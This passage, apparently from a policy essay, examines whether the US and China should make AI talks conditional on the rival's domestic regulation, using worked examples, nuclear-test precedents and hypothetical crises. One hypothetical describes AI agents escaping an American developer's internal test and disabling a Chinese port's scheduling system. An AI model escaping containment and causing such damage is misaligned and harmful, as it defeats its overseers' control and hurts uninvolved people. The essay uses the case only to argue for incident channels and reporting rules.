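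However, Trump was responding to calls for his administration to slow AI down, and Cruz was describing secret influence, not a published demand. Neither needed an essay from Beijing to make his accusation, so the essay may have done reformers little additional harm. Support for stricter chip controls also didn't protect Amodei's proposals from the charge of helping China.

A small additional harm could still decide a close vote. In the new Senate, an AI bill will need at least four Republicans to end a filibuster, and those four would be the easiest to accuse of doing what Beijing asked. An American demand could do similar damage in China. A Chinese researcher who proposed letting outside evaluators into DeepSeek would be repeating an idea from Amodei, whose essay Global Times called a "Cold War playbook".

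This objection applies only when a state demands regulation from its rival. A government that sets the requirement for itself can present the law as its own idea, as long as the rival stays quiet about it.

### Excuses and changing standards

A government that complies with a precondition also has to worry about what happens next:

1. Someone has to judge whether a state has met the condition.
2. That judge is usually the government that set it.
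3. If that government doesn't want talks, it can call any law insufficient.
4. So a state cannot count on getting talks in return for regulating.

The Yuyuan Tantian account did not go back on its condition in its post of 19 September, although it appeared to. Three weeks after complaining that Washington did not restrain its companies, the account dismissed Amodei's essay, an American call for restraint. But the essay was a proposal from a company executive, and no law had changed.

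Written terms can also limit the discretion of whoever judges compliance. Congress put its conditions for nuclear exports to China into a statute in 1985, and this later helped American officials resist new demands from legislators after China issued its export rules. But written terms do not guarantee a prompt reward. The Jackson-Vanik amendment stayed in force against Russia for years after Russia had complied.

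A rival would probably trust the terms only if it had a say in writing them, which requires negotiation. A fair precondition for limits is therefore possible only if some talks come first. Governments can also abuse conditions they set for themselves. A president who promised to negotiate once Congress had passed an "adequate" AI law could avoid talks by calling every bill inadequate.

### A cyber incident with no talks under way

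Suppose that throughout 2027 Beijing insists on the Chinese writer's condition that the United States regulate its AI developers before talks begin. Congress passes no AI law, and the two governments hold no talks and have no channel for discussing AI. During an internal test, an American developer's AI agents escape onto the internet and disable the scheduling system of a large Chinese port. Within hours, Chinese investigators trace the traffic to a data centre in the United States.

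Xiao has warned that distrustful governments may have little time or information to distinguish a technical failure from an attack, and that an accident could lead to retaliation. Suppose that in this case Beijing initially sees a 50% chance that Washington ordered the attack. An American denial should barely change that estimate, because a guilty government would deny it too.

A warning sent before China noticed anything would be much better evidence. If Washington would send one after 60% of accidents but only 5% of deliberate attacks, Beijing should lower its estimate of the probability of an attack from 50% to about 8% when it receives a warning. If no warning came, it should raise the estimate to about 70%.

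Without a channel, American officials who knew about the escape might lose hours finding someone in Beijing who would believe them. The case counts heavily against making all talks wait for regulation, but it also shows why a channel without domestic reporting rules could be dangerous. If Beijing overestimated how quickly Washington learns about accidents at American companies, it would take Washington's ignorance of an accident as a sign of guilt. Washington would need information from inside the developer within hours, which no American law now guarantees.

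On the first day, it would matter less whether the United States had shown good faith or applied its rules consistently. Practical help might not depend on talks either. Xie pointed out that an open-weight Chinese model helped stop the Hugging Face attack in July. Responders to the port attack could download such a model without asking either government, but they would not learn from it whether Washington had ordered the attack.

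### An audit law that the rival calls insufficient

Suppose Congress passes a version of the FRONTIER Act in 2027 and licensed bodies begin examining the largest American developers. Chinese officials welcome the law but say it isn't enough for substantive talks. They object that the law does not address the hidden identification of users or cover military models, and that the Commerce Department licenses the auditors.

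The complaint about identification would be fair, because the August 2026 essay raised that issue. The complaint about military models would be a new demand. It would be unclear whether the complaint about auditors was new, because the Chinese writer never defined "third party".

Whether the United States should regret the law depends on its value at home. In the earlier model, audits impose a burden of 12 units. If their domestic safety benefit is worth 15, Congress should keep them even though Beijing has refused to talk. If it is worth only 5, Congress has accepted a net loss of 7 units for talks that did not happen. A state that regulates first should therefore choose rules it would be content to keep if its rival never agreed to talk.

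The refusal would still do political damage. Members of Congress who had voted for the law partly to make talks possible would be reluctant to trust a Chinese condition again, and their opponents would say they had warned against it. Washington could at least show other governments that it had acted and that Beijing had asked for more.

The roles could also be reversed. Beijing might order audits of DeepSeek and Moonshot at Washington's request, only for American officials to object that no independent Chinese court could enforce them. The objection would be true, but Washington would have known that when it made the request. Chinese officials who had supported the audits would have the same reason to feel cheated. A government that sets a condition can reduce this danger by publishing its likely objections beforehand, though it would give up an easy excuse later.

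### Other ways to order the steps

The two governments could discuss incidents without preconditions and require domestic regulation only before talks on limits. This fits the Chinese writer's wording, which requires proof only before "substantive" discussions. In the port case, the officials would already know how to contact each other, and in the audit case, the channel could stay open despite a dispute over the law.

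Talks about incidents are hard to separate from talks about limits. Anyone investigating the port attack would ask why the developer's tests had missed the danger, and then what tests to require. Xiao's proposed technical working group would discuss both incident reports and testing before release. One solution would be to let officials exchange information on any subject and apply the precondition only when one side asks the other to accept a binding limit.

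The two governments could also commit simultaneously. Each would draft a rule and show it to the other, and both rules would take effect on the same date once each country had adopted its own. The essay's offer to test and restrict dangerous capabilities jointly would suit this method, as would Xie's remark about installing brakes together. Reformers in each country could point to the other's draft, and neither side could easily call a text insufficient after accepting it. But Beijing could issue its rule within weeks and then wait years for Congress. The method would also not help the port until both rules were in force, so the governments would still need a channel until then.

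A state could instead regulate now, with rules that lapse if its rival does not follow within, say, two years. Governments tried something similar with nuclear tests. The Soviet Union stopped testing in August 1985 and invited the United States to do the same. The Americans went on testing, and the Soviet Union resumed in February 1987. In 1992 Congress banned American tests after September 1996 unless another country tested after that date. India and Pakistan did so in May 1998, which ended the legal ban, but the United States did not resume testing because it had little wish to.

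AI audits would raise the same problem. If they are worth 15 to the United States and cost 12, the United States would hurt itself by ending them because China had not copied them, so Beijing would have little reason to believe a threat to do so. A lapse clause makes more sense for a rule that a country would not want to keep if its rival had no such rule, such as Amodei's 60-to-90-day wait. Beijing might match the wait if it feared rapid American progress more than it minded slowing its own companies. If it refused, the American rule would lapse and developers would no longer have to wait.

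Those developers would then have a reason to want China to refuse, and to lobby against any finding that Chinese rules were comparable. American officials would make that finding, so Beijing could pass a law and then be told it was not good enough, the same risk Washington faced in the audit case.
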